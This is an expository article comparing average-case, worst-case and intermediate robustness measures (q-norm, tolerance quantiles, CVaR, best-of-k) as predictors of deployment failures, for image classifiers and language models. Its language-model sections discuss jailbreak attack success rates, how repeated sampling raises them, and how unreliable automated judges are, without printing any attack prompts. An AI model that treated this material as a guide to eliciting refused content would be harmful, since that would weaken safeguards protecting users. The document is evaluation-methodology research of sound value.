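# Whether intermediate robustness measures predict deployment failures better than average-case or worst-case measures

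## Average-case and worst-case robustness, and what lies between them

Robustness, in machine learning, is a system's ability to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when its inputs differ from its training data. Researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways. An average-case measure is the mean failure rate over inputs or disturbances drawn from a stated distribution, such as the share of a thousand photographs that a classifier mislabels after testers add random noise. A worst-case measure indicates whether any input in an allowed set causes a failure, and testers estimate it by searching that set for the most damaging input they can find.

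Average-case and worst-case robustness can differ greatly for the same system. Suppose an image classifier labels every photograph in a test set correctly, but 1 in 10,000 small disturbances to each photograph causes a wrong label. Its average-case accuracy is 99.99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because every photograph has some disturbance that causes an error. A far worse classifier that fails on half of the disturbances to each photograph also has a worst-case accuracy of zero. A tester who tries 100 random disturbances on one photograph has about a 1% chance of seeing the first classifier fail.

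A deployment failure is an error or harmful output that occurs when real users, operators or attackers use a released system. Whether average-case or worst-case measures predict such failures is an empirical question, as is whether intermediate measures predict them better. Intermediate measures give bad outcomes more weight than the mean does, without depending only on the worst one. They include tail quantiles, the share of disturbances that a model tolerates, and attack success within a fixed number of tries.

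### Corruption accuracy

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which became a standard average-case test for image classifiers. They used algorithms to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways. Some corruptions imitate a poor camera (noise, blur), some imitate weather (snow, frost, fog), and some come from digital processing, such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Classifiers are meant to be trained on ordinary images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions.

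Corruption accuracy is the mean share of these damaged images that the classifier labels correctly. The benchmark's main score, the mean corruption error (mCE), also adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. For each corruption type, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scores 76.7.

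A second version of the score first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it counts only the extra errors that the damage causes. The progress from AlexNet to ResNet disappears on this version. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on foggy pictures mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all pictures.

An average-case measure depends on the distribution it averages over. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness using probabilities that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their benchmark, ImageNet-C, gives all 15 corruption types equal weight. A photo-sharing service encounters JPEG compression constantly and snow only occasionally, so even a perfectly measured ImageNet-C average would not reflect the mix of corruptions that service receives.

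### Norm-bounded attacks

A worst-case test must limit how much the tester can change an image, because otherwise the tester could replace it with a different one. In image classification the limit is usually a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius, which is the largest size allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest shift in any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value shift by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change. All the images within the radius form the norm ball around the original, and any image in the ball that the classifier mislabels is an adversarial example.

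Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal into a formula that most later work adopted:

mean over images x with labels y of [ max over changes δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The maximum is inside the mean, so the score takes the worst-case loss for each image and then averages over images, as any test score does.

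Researchers report attack accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack program has searched the ball. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the current numbers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the leaderboard lists 98 defended models at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They average 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under attack. The best of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so for nearly one image in five, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 turns a right answer into a wrong one. The best undefended classifiers get 99.5% of the clean images right.

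A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack proves very little, because the program may have searched badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into one automatic test and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences. A version of the test that takes slightly more computation gave lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one classifier. With the standard version, accuracy was more than 10% lower than reported for 13 classifiers.

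Published accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, and it can fall whenever someone writes a better attack. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given radius fools them, but Croce and Hein judged these not yet competitive with the best defences without proofs at large radii. So in practice, the reported worst case is nearly always the worst result that a particular search found with a particular amount of computing.

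These two kinds of test developed in separate communities. Speech recognition researchers have tested on recordings with street noise and background chatter since at least 2000, and Hendrycks and Dietterich cite that work as a model of attention to common corruptions. The worst-case formula comes from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that plans for the least favourable outcome, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. It reached deep learning after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that invisible changes to an image could fool a network. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) still described the field as divided between the two. Intermediate measures also have older precedents. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares them with control theory and with smoothed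 analysis, a way of studying algorithms. Researchers in both areas often ask for good behaviour with high probability instead of in every case.

### Which inputs, and which aggregation rule

Corruption accuracy and attack accuracy differ in two ways that people tend to conflate. They use different inputs, simulated fog for corruption accuracy and tiny pixel changes for attack accuracy. They also use different aggregation rules, which combine many outcomes into one number. The rule could be a mean, a quantile, the best of k tries or a maximum. In Rice and colleagues' formulas, the average-case and worst-case losses differ only in the inner term, which is a mean over disturbances for the average case and a maximum for the worst case.

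Any set of inputs can be combined with any scoring rule. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), for example, keeps the norm ball but measures the probability that a randomly disturbed image keeps its correct label. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test that applies a worst-case rule to unmodified images. The test takes neighbouring video frames, which look nearly the same to a person, and scores each classifier on the frame it handles worst. The paper calls a shift natural when the test set uses only unmodified images, and synthetic when someone altered existing images to test robustness.

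| Inputs | Mean over the inputs | Worst of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated corruptions | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy on whichever of the 75 corruptions hurts each image most |
| Norm ball around each image | Chance that a random small change leaves the label correct | Attack accuracy |
| Neighbouring video frames | Ordinary accuracy over the frames | Worst-frame accuracy |

If corruption accuracy predicted deployment failures better than attack accuracy does, the reason might be that fog resembles the conditions cameras encounter and tuned pixel noise does not. It might equally be that the mean summarizes performance better than the worst case. Comparing the two measures cannot separate these explanations, because they differ in both the inputs and the rule for summarizing performance. The case for intermediate measures is mostly about the summary rule, so testing it requires holding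 the inputs fixed.

### Language models

Both choices get harder with language models, starting with the inputs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper which argues that research on attacking and defending these models is making little progress, explain why no norm ball carries over. For an image classifier the right answer depends on the image. Turning a cat into a dog is no attack, so the radius is there to keep the cat a cat. For a language model the requirement is usually that it should never produce certain content, whatever the user typed. No prompt is too far from some original to count. The inputs are then all possible prompts, and there is no agreed line around the ones that matter. (Asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just typed in will often "work", and reveals nothing.)

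A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Deciding whether an attempt has worked is harder than checking a label, because the output is free text that a judge must assess. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Results are usually summarized as the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this name is misleading, since the measure normally gives the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, not the share of attacks that succeeded. When k attempts are allowed per request, the measure becomes the attack success rate at k (ASR@k), which is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. ASR@k has the same structure as the formula of Mądry and colleagues, with a maximum over attempts inside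 a mean over requests.

The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 restated the request without answering it, which explains much of the gap. However, nobody checked the strictest judge against human labels, so 2.7% is not established as the true rate.

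Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate for single attempts is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. They give an example of two models with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two. Rules that look for one success among many tries make false alarms worse. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, will find a "success" somewhere in 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time.

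The remaining difference from image classifiers is that the same prompt does not always get the same answer. Most deployed language models pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds. A judge classified each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses in more than one category. Some changed category even at temperature zero, where the model should in principle give the same response every time. Larsen attributes this to hardware arithmetic and noise in the judge.

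A single test can therefore miss behaviour that repeated asking would find. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, none of the 50 unaltered requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B, Meta's open model, when asked once. When each was asked 100 times, half drew at least one response that the strictest judge counted as harmful. The 50% figure is uncertain, because some of the outputs were incoherent and picking the worst of 100 gives the judge 100 chances to be wrong. An increase is expected, though. If the elicitation probability p is the chance that one sampled response to a given query shows the behaviour in question, then k independent tries produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen and colleagues note that a p of 1% becomes about 60% after 90 tries.

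The mean success rate can stay flat while the best-of-k rate rises, even when both are computed from the same responses. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed steadily as sampling became more random, because the risk was spread over more requests. For example, ten requests have a mean success rate of 20% if two always succeed and eight never do, or if each succeeds 20% of the time. With 49 tries per request, only two requests succeed at least once in the first case, while almost certainly all ten do in the second.

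Comparing results measured under different rules has already produced doubtful conclusions. In one well-known comparison, a new attack method had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method was allowed 392 responses per request, while the older method was allowed one.

### Two kinds of deployment failure

Deployed systems fail in at least two quite different ways, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers both. In the first, an ordinary user sends an unusual but innocent input, such as a photograph taken in odd light or a question phrased in a way that the training data hardly covered, and the system handles it badly. In the second, a person is trying to make the system misbehave. A recent public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies.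 Attackers have some skill and patience, but their attempts, time and computing power are limited.

Failures in ordinary use also accumulate differently from failures under attack. Innocent users do not search for failures, so the operator sees these failures in proportion to how often they occur across all use, whereas an attacker can discard ninety refusals and use the one answer that worked.

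## What it takes for a measure to predict deployment failures

Predicting deployment failures can mean at least four things, and a measure that does one of them well may do another badly. A buyer choosing between systems needs them ranked by how often they will fail. A developer about to replace one version with the next needs to know whether a given failure will become more or less common. A team that handles complaints needs the failure rate, such as 20 per 100,000 conversations. If a single failure would be a disaster, the measure must predict whether it will happen at least once in n uses.

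In an invented example, three chatbots will each handle one million conversations, and a tester has two measures of a rare, serious failure. Measure X is the failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts. Measure Y is a direct but noisy estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

| Chatbot | True rate per million conversations | True chance of at least one failure | Measure X | Measure Y, per million |
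|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10% | 1% | 0.14 |
| B | 0.12 | 11% | 2% | 0.12 |
| C | 0.15 | 14% | 3% | 0.10 |

Measure X ranks the chatbots perfectly, but treating it as the failure rate in use would mean expecting at least 10,000 failures from each, when the most likely number is zero. Measure Y ranks them backwards, but its implied chances of at least one failure (13%, 11% and 10%) are all within five percentage points of the true chances. X therefore suits the buyer, and Y suits the operator who needs to know whether the failure will happen at all.

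With enough data from earlier models, a tester can use a measure like X to forecast a rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for one of the comparison methods in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on difficult prompts to the rates in real use, then used it to predict the next model's rate. This works only if the next model follows the same line.

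### Scoring the forecasts

Researchers usually score rankings by correlation. A rank correlation is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one and −1 when it is reversed. In the example, X scores 1 and Y scores −1. Pearson correlation measures how closely predicted and actual values follow a straight line, and for rare failures researchers often compute it on the logarithms of the rates. Multiplying every forecast by ten changes neither correlation, so a high correlation is no evidence that the predicted rates are right.

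Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that correctly predict whether a failure's rate will rise or fall. Guessing is right about half the time. Many small changes are noise, so Williams and colleagues also report directional accuracy for failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Forecasts of failure rates need an error measure that works for rare events. If the forecast is 1 in a million and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the absolute error is only about 0.001, although the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Williams and colleagues use a multiplicative error, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller, so 2 means the forecast is too high or too low by a factor of two. To avoid dividing by zero, they count K failures in N conversations as a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference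 between the base-10 logarithms of the rates, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten. It also reports the absolute error, which is more informative when probabilities are large, and how often forecasts are too low, since underestimates give developers a false sense of security.

For the chance of at least one failure, suppose that n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response. Jones and colleagues call the result the aggregate risk:

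1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When each use has a small probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n uses depends almost entirely on the sum of those probabilities, which is n times the mean. So for ordinary use, knowing the exact mean failure rate would make an intermediate measure unnecessary. But a small test can miss the queries that account for most of the mean. If one query in 10,000 always fails and the others never do, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet 100,000 uses will produce about ten.

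These forecasts are also hard to check. A deployment either has the failure or it doesn't, so a forecast of 10% is consistent with both results. Jones and colleagues get around this by dividing a large pool of queries into many separate pairs of small "test" and large "deployment" sets, and checking a forecast on each pair.

### Simple forecasts that a measure has to beat

Successive versions of a product tend to behave alike, so "nothing changes" is often a good forecast. It requires no testing of the new version, and a measure that can't beat it adds no information. Williams and colleagues compared this baseline with their own method, which has the unreleased model answer real past conversations. Across 60 combinations of failure type and release, the correlation between their method's predicted rates and the actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale. However, any forecast that separates common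 failure types from rare ones will correlate well, and for one type the method's forecast was 21 times too low. On the newest model in the study, the method beat "nothing changes" for 11 of 20 failure types and was no better overall.

Among the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it won 8. Those are the cases where a forecast is most useful, although nobody knows in advance which they will be. (A coin would win 8 or more out of 11 about one time in nine.)

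When researchers compare many image classifiers instead of successive versions of one system, the simple baseline to beat is ordinary test accuracy. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Ordinary accuracy therefore confounds a ranking based on shifted accuracy alone, because the ranking mixes how good a model is in general with how well it copes with the shift.

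To separate them, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model's effective robustness is acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy expected from its standard accuracy. β is a line fitted to models that had no special robustness training. In a study of 204 classifiers, that line fits some shifted test sets almost perfectly. Suppose β is 70% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 80% for a model with 90%. If the first model's shifted accuracy is 75% and the second's is 76%, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points.

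High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. A training method could lower a classifier's standard accuracy from 80% to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 70% to 55%. If the line predicts 45% shifted accuracy for a model with 60% standard accuracy, the classifier's effective robustness is +10 points, yet it makes more mistakes on both test sets than before. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, which here is −15 points.

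Better classifiers tend to score better on everything, including corrupted images and photographs from new sources, so a robustness measure can correlate with accuracy on shifted data just because both follow ordinary accuracy. A buyer may not care why the measure predicts failures, but has no reason to run the extra test if ordinary accuracy already gives the same ranking.

### Which outcomes count as deployment

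Researchers who claim to predict failures differ greatly in what they predict. The strongest evidence comes from failure rates in logs of real use, because the users, the requests and the released system are all real. But logs have gaps, and those used by Williams and colleagues leave out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, programmatic access and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues also used an automatic grader to decide which responses were failures, both in the forecast and in the log. If that grader wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred, the error raises both the predicted and the observed failure rates, so the forecast looks accurate partly because both rates contain the same error.

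Next come the results of human attackers in competitions and organized red teaming, where people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can learn from it. Like real attackers, they run out of time and ideas, but organizers recruited and often paid them, and they didn't risk being banned or arrested. Their results also have little bearing on ordinary use. For failures under attack, I would rank them close to logs, because successful attackers may be hard to tell from other users in logs.

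Naturally shifted test sets are weaker evidence. The photographs are real, but researchers chose the shift and nobody relies on the labels. Some sets are also less natural than the name suggests. ImageNet-A, which Taori and colleagues use, has only unmodified photographs, but it includes only those that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified.

The weakest outcome to check a forecast against is a larger sample from the same test generator. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. Their method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which holds here because the same generator produced both sets, so the check tests extrapolation to a larger sample but not to deployment. A method that fails this check is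 unlikely to work on real traffic, but one that passes can still fail if real users ask for different things or adapt when the model refuses.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Much of the evidence on language models consists of attack success rates, and using one to predict another assumes that the two are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that they often aren't. They set two conditions for a valid comparison, which rely on the difference between an estimate, the number an experiment produces, and an estimand, the quantity that number is meant to approximate. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. The second, measurement validity, is that each estimate approximates its estimand without systematic error.

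The comparison they criticized set success in one try against success in any of 392 tries. They liken this mistake to calling a drug better because more of its patients were alive after two years than another drug's patients were after three. Confidence intervals don't help, because the two numbers would still measure different things.

They propose making an estimand explicit with a probabilistic threat model, which specifies a criterion for success, a distribution of attack goals, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and access. Each part has a counterpart in deployment, so an ASR@100 on a list of chemistry questions predicts real misuse only if misusers want similar things, make about 100 tries, and would count the same responses as successes.

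A measure can be invalid before any attack starts, because some of the requests labeled "harmful" may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which each model complied with between 31% and 52% of 160 such requests without a jailbreak. One request asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten political requests clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

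They also asked Llama 2 7B the 160 unaltered requests 50 times each with very random sampling, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. The original study's best jailbreak reached 88% on that model when also allowed about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack method clearly has to beat simple repetition.

### How often judges are wrong

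The remaining threat to validity is the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt.

Wan and colleagues then had eight judges from this literature assess the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 7B and half from the newer Llama 3 8B. One researcher also labelled every response by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), and another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The other six put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

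The judges were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 successes in the human labels. When most responses are refusals, a judge can have high overall agreement and still be wrong about the few cases that determine the attack success rate. In an extreme case from *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), a small model used as a judge agreed with the reference judge on 78% of 900 responses without marking any as compliant, while the reference judge marked 128. On another set of 900 responses, eight judges' compliance rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Without the three smallest judges, the highest rate was about twice the lowest.

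Comparisons with human labels show that automated judges both miss successful attacks and raise false alarms. The three-judge system behind *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, and 33% of those in biology. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of its alarms was false. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%, and two of them raised fewer false alarms than the classifier. Gao hadn't tuned the prompts to these models, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

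How much a judge's errors matter depends on what is being forecast. A judge that misses a quarter of every system's successes understates all the rates but preserves the ranking for single attempts. If the errors differ between systems, the ranking can change. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the output could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points, and models differ in style. Judge errors are less likely to change a ranking when the difference is large. For example, all eight judges in the study by Wan and colleagues ranked the same attack method above another, by 58 to 91 points.

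False alarms have the largest effect on measures that allow many tries. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than guessing. This result doesn't show how judges perform on ordinary responses, because the first judge had flagged every response in the sample, many of them wrongly. The labels also don't cover successful attacks that the first judge missed.

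Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful. On one small model, this moved the method that drew the most samples, up to 10,000 per request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is crude and can lower the rate too much, because when a request has ten flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the chance that any single one is. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

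## Quantile, norm-based and repeated-attempt measures

The intermediate measures are also easy to compare on the hypothetical classifier that fails on 1 in 10,000 random disturbances of each photograph. On any one photograph, its loss is 1 on those disturbances and 0 on the rest, so its mean loss is 0.0001 and its maximum loss is 1.

### The q-norm of the loss

Rice and colleagues connect the mean and the maximum with a single formula, the q-norm of the loss over disturbances:

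(mean over disturbances of loss^q)^(1/q)

Raising each loss to the power q before averaging gives large losses more weight, and taking the qth root of the average returns the result to the original scale. At q = 1 the formula is the ordinary mean, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. This norm combines losses and is separate from the ℓ∞ norm that limits how far an image may change, so a tester can also use the loss norm for rotations or crops.

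In the invented case the mean of loss^q is 0.0001 whatever q is, because 1 to any power is 1. The q-norm is therefore 0.0001^(1/q), which is 0.0001 at q = 1, 0.01 at q = 2, about 0.40 at q = 10 and 0.91 at q = 100.

The 0.40 is not a failure rate or any other probability, and q = 10 does not correspond to any familiar kind of opponent. The closest description, based on the identity Rice and colleagues use to compute the norm, is an opponent who picks each disturbance with probability proportional to its ordinary probability times loss^t. At t = 0 the opponent picks disturbances at their ordinary probabilities, and as t rises the opponent increasingly favours damaging ones. The logarithm of the q-norm is the opponent's expected log loss, averaged evenly over t from 0 to q.

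### A tolerated share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, objected that q has no clear relation to how robust a classifier is, which makes it hard to choose. They replaced it with a tolerance ρ, the share of disturbances on which the classifier is allowed to fail. A photograph counts as a failure when

P(wrong label on a random disturbance) > ρ

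Quantile accuracy, ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of photographs that pass. For a graded loss, the measure is the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the disturbances. In finance, this quantity is called value at risk.

With a tolerance of 1%, the photograph in the invented case passes and its quantile is 0. The quantile stays at 0 for any tolerance down to 1 in 10,000, and below that it is 1. Since 0 is lower than the mean of 0.0001, the quantile does not always lie between the mean and the maximum. It depends on how often bad outcomes occur, but not on how bad they are within the tolerated share.

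Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, describe the matching adversary as a "lazy adversary", who chooses a set of disturbances and a distribution over them, then uses one drawn at random. A photograph fails the test if this adversary's chance of success is greater than ρ.

For images, such a test can be much easier to pass than it sounds. Robey and colleagues analysed linear classifiers, which draw a flat boundary between two classes, under disturbances drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball. A worst-case disturbance can push an image towards the boundary by the full radius of the ball. In a space with many dimensions, a random disturbance usually runs almost parallel to the boundary, so it hardly moves the image towards it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a linear classifier with a tolerance of 1% only has to withstand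 a push of about 4% of the radius. With a tolerance of one in a million, the figure is still only about 9%.

Robey and colleagues present this as an advantage. In their model, for any tolerance above zero, the accuracy that a classifier must give up to be probabilistically robust shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the accuracy it must give up for worst-case robustness does not shrink. But probabilistic robustness requires giving up little accuracy because it is a weak requirement, so a high quantile accuracy gives little assurance against someone who searches for failures.

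### The mean of the worst tail

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst share ρ of disturbances. Unlike the quantile, it takes account of how bad those outcomes are. Its general formula is

CVaR = minimum over α of [ α + (mean of max(loss − α, 0)) / ρ ]

In the invented case with ρ = 1%, the minimum is at α = 0, and the result is 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. The worst 1% of 10,000 disturbances is 100, one with a loss of 1 and 99 with a loss of 0, so their mean loss is 0.01.

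The formula with α gives the correct CVaR whether or not losses vary continuously. The common description of CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile is correct only when they do. Here the quantile is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so that description would give the ordinary mean of 0.0001.

The corresponding opponent can make any disturbance up to 1/ρ times as likely as it would be by chance, but cannot choose one outright. With ρ = 1%, the opponent can make the damaging disturbance 100 times as likely, raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01.

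CVaR is never smaller than the quantile at the same ρ, and standard training methods can minimize CVaR but cannot easily minimize the quantile. Robey and colleagues therefore train their classifiers on CVaR and test them with quantile accuracy.

### At least one failure in k tries

If the lazy adversary draws k times instead of once and keeps the most damaging result, the chance of at least one failure follows the same formula as repeated sampling from a language model:

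1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is now the share of disturbances that cause a failure. In the invented case this chance is about 9.5% in 1,000 tries and 63% in 10,000. With a graded loss, the measure is the expected value of the largest of k losses.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that the opponent recognizes success and learns nothing from failures, and that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond using up one attempt. When these assumptions fail, actual success rates can grow faster or slower with k than the formula implies.

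Making k random tries can multiply the chance of a failure by at most k, and the opponent in CVaR can multiply it by up to the same factor when ρ = 1/k. The mean of the worst 1/k of disturbances is therefore an upper limit on the expected worst of k tries. If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 draws, this limit is 10% for 1,000 tries, and the actual chance of a failure is 9.5%. For 10,000 tries the figures are 100% and 63%, because random tries can all miss the failure.

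### A pair of classifiers that changes order

For a single photograph that is classified either right or wrong, all these measures depend only on p. None of them can rank a classifier above one with a lower p, although some produce ties. They can rank classifiers in different orders only when losses are graded or the score covers many inputs.

Suppose classifier A fails on 1 in 10,000 disturbances of every photograph, as in the invented case. Classifier B fails on every disturbance of 1 photograph in 1,000 and never fails on the others. The table gives each measure averaged over photographs.

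| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate (q = 1) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | A |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 0.40 | 0.001 | B |
| Share of photographs failing the 1% tolerance | 0 | 0.001 | A |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 | B |
| At least one failure in 1,000 tries | 0.095 | 0.001 | B |
| Any failure at all | 1 | 0.001 | B |

A's mean failure rate is a tenth of B's, but B does better on most of the other measures because its failures are concentrated in a few photographs. Trying again does not help an opponent on a photograph where B never fails. The ranking of A and B reverses just above q = 1.3, at a tail share below 10%, and beyond ten tries.

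The intermediate measures also rank A and B differently. The 1% tolerance gives the same ranking as the mean, while the others give the same ranking as the maximum. With a tolerance below 1 in 10,000, all of A's photographs would fail and the ranking would favor B. So "intermediate measures predict better than the mean" is several claims, one for each measure, and they can't all be true of the same deployment.

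Each ranking is right for some use. If each photograph gets one random disturbance, A makes a tenth as many mistakes as B. An opponent with 1,000 tries at each photograph succeeds on 9.5% of photographs against A and 0.1% against B.

### Estimating the norm at high q

At high q, the norm depends almost entirely on the largest losses, which random sampling seldom finds. In the invented case, where the true norm at q = 10 is 0.40, a tester who draws 500 disturbances has a 95% chance of finding no failure and estimating the norm as 0. If the tester finds one failure, the estimate is (1/500)^(1/10), or about 0.54. Path sampling, the method that Rice and colleagues use, is designed to find high losses. It starts with a random disturbance and moves step by step to others, favouring each in proportion to its ordinary probability times loss^t, while t rises from 0 to q. When the loss has a gradient,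 the sampler follows it with some added randomness, much as an attack program would. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses visited. The method requires a loss that is always above zero, so it works for the smooth losses used in training but not for the pass-or-fail case above.

### What happened with trained networks

Rice and colleagues compared three ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier: on ordinary images, on randomly disturbed images, and on the most damaging images an attack program could find (adversarial training). They drew disturbances uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03 and estimated the q-norm by path sampling. Lower numbers are better, and the last column is the loss under a strong attack.

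| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random disturbances | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network is the worst of the three at q = 1, second at q = 10 and best from q = 100 onward. The ranking can therefore change with q in practice as well as in invented cases. Even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case for the other two networks.

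The estimation method also changed the ranking. With random sampling at q = 100, the network trained on random disturbances scored 0.717 and the adversarially trained one 0.743, so the first looked slightly better. Path sampling, with about the same amount of computing, gave 1.490 and 0.743. Rice and colleagues have no exact value to check against and treat the higher estimate as more accurate, which is reasonable because random sampling tends to miss the largest losses.

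Robey and colleagues found that changing the tolerance could also reorder classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with random disturbances up to 8/255, ordinary training did better than adversarial training at a 10% tolerance (86.35% of images passed, compared with 83.18%) but worse at a 1% tolerance (79.17%, compared with 82.32%).

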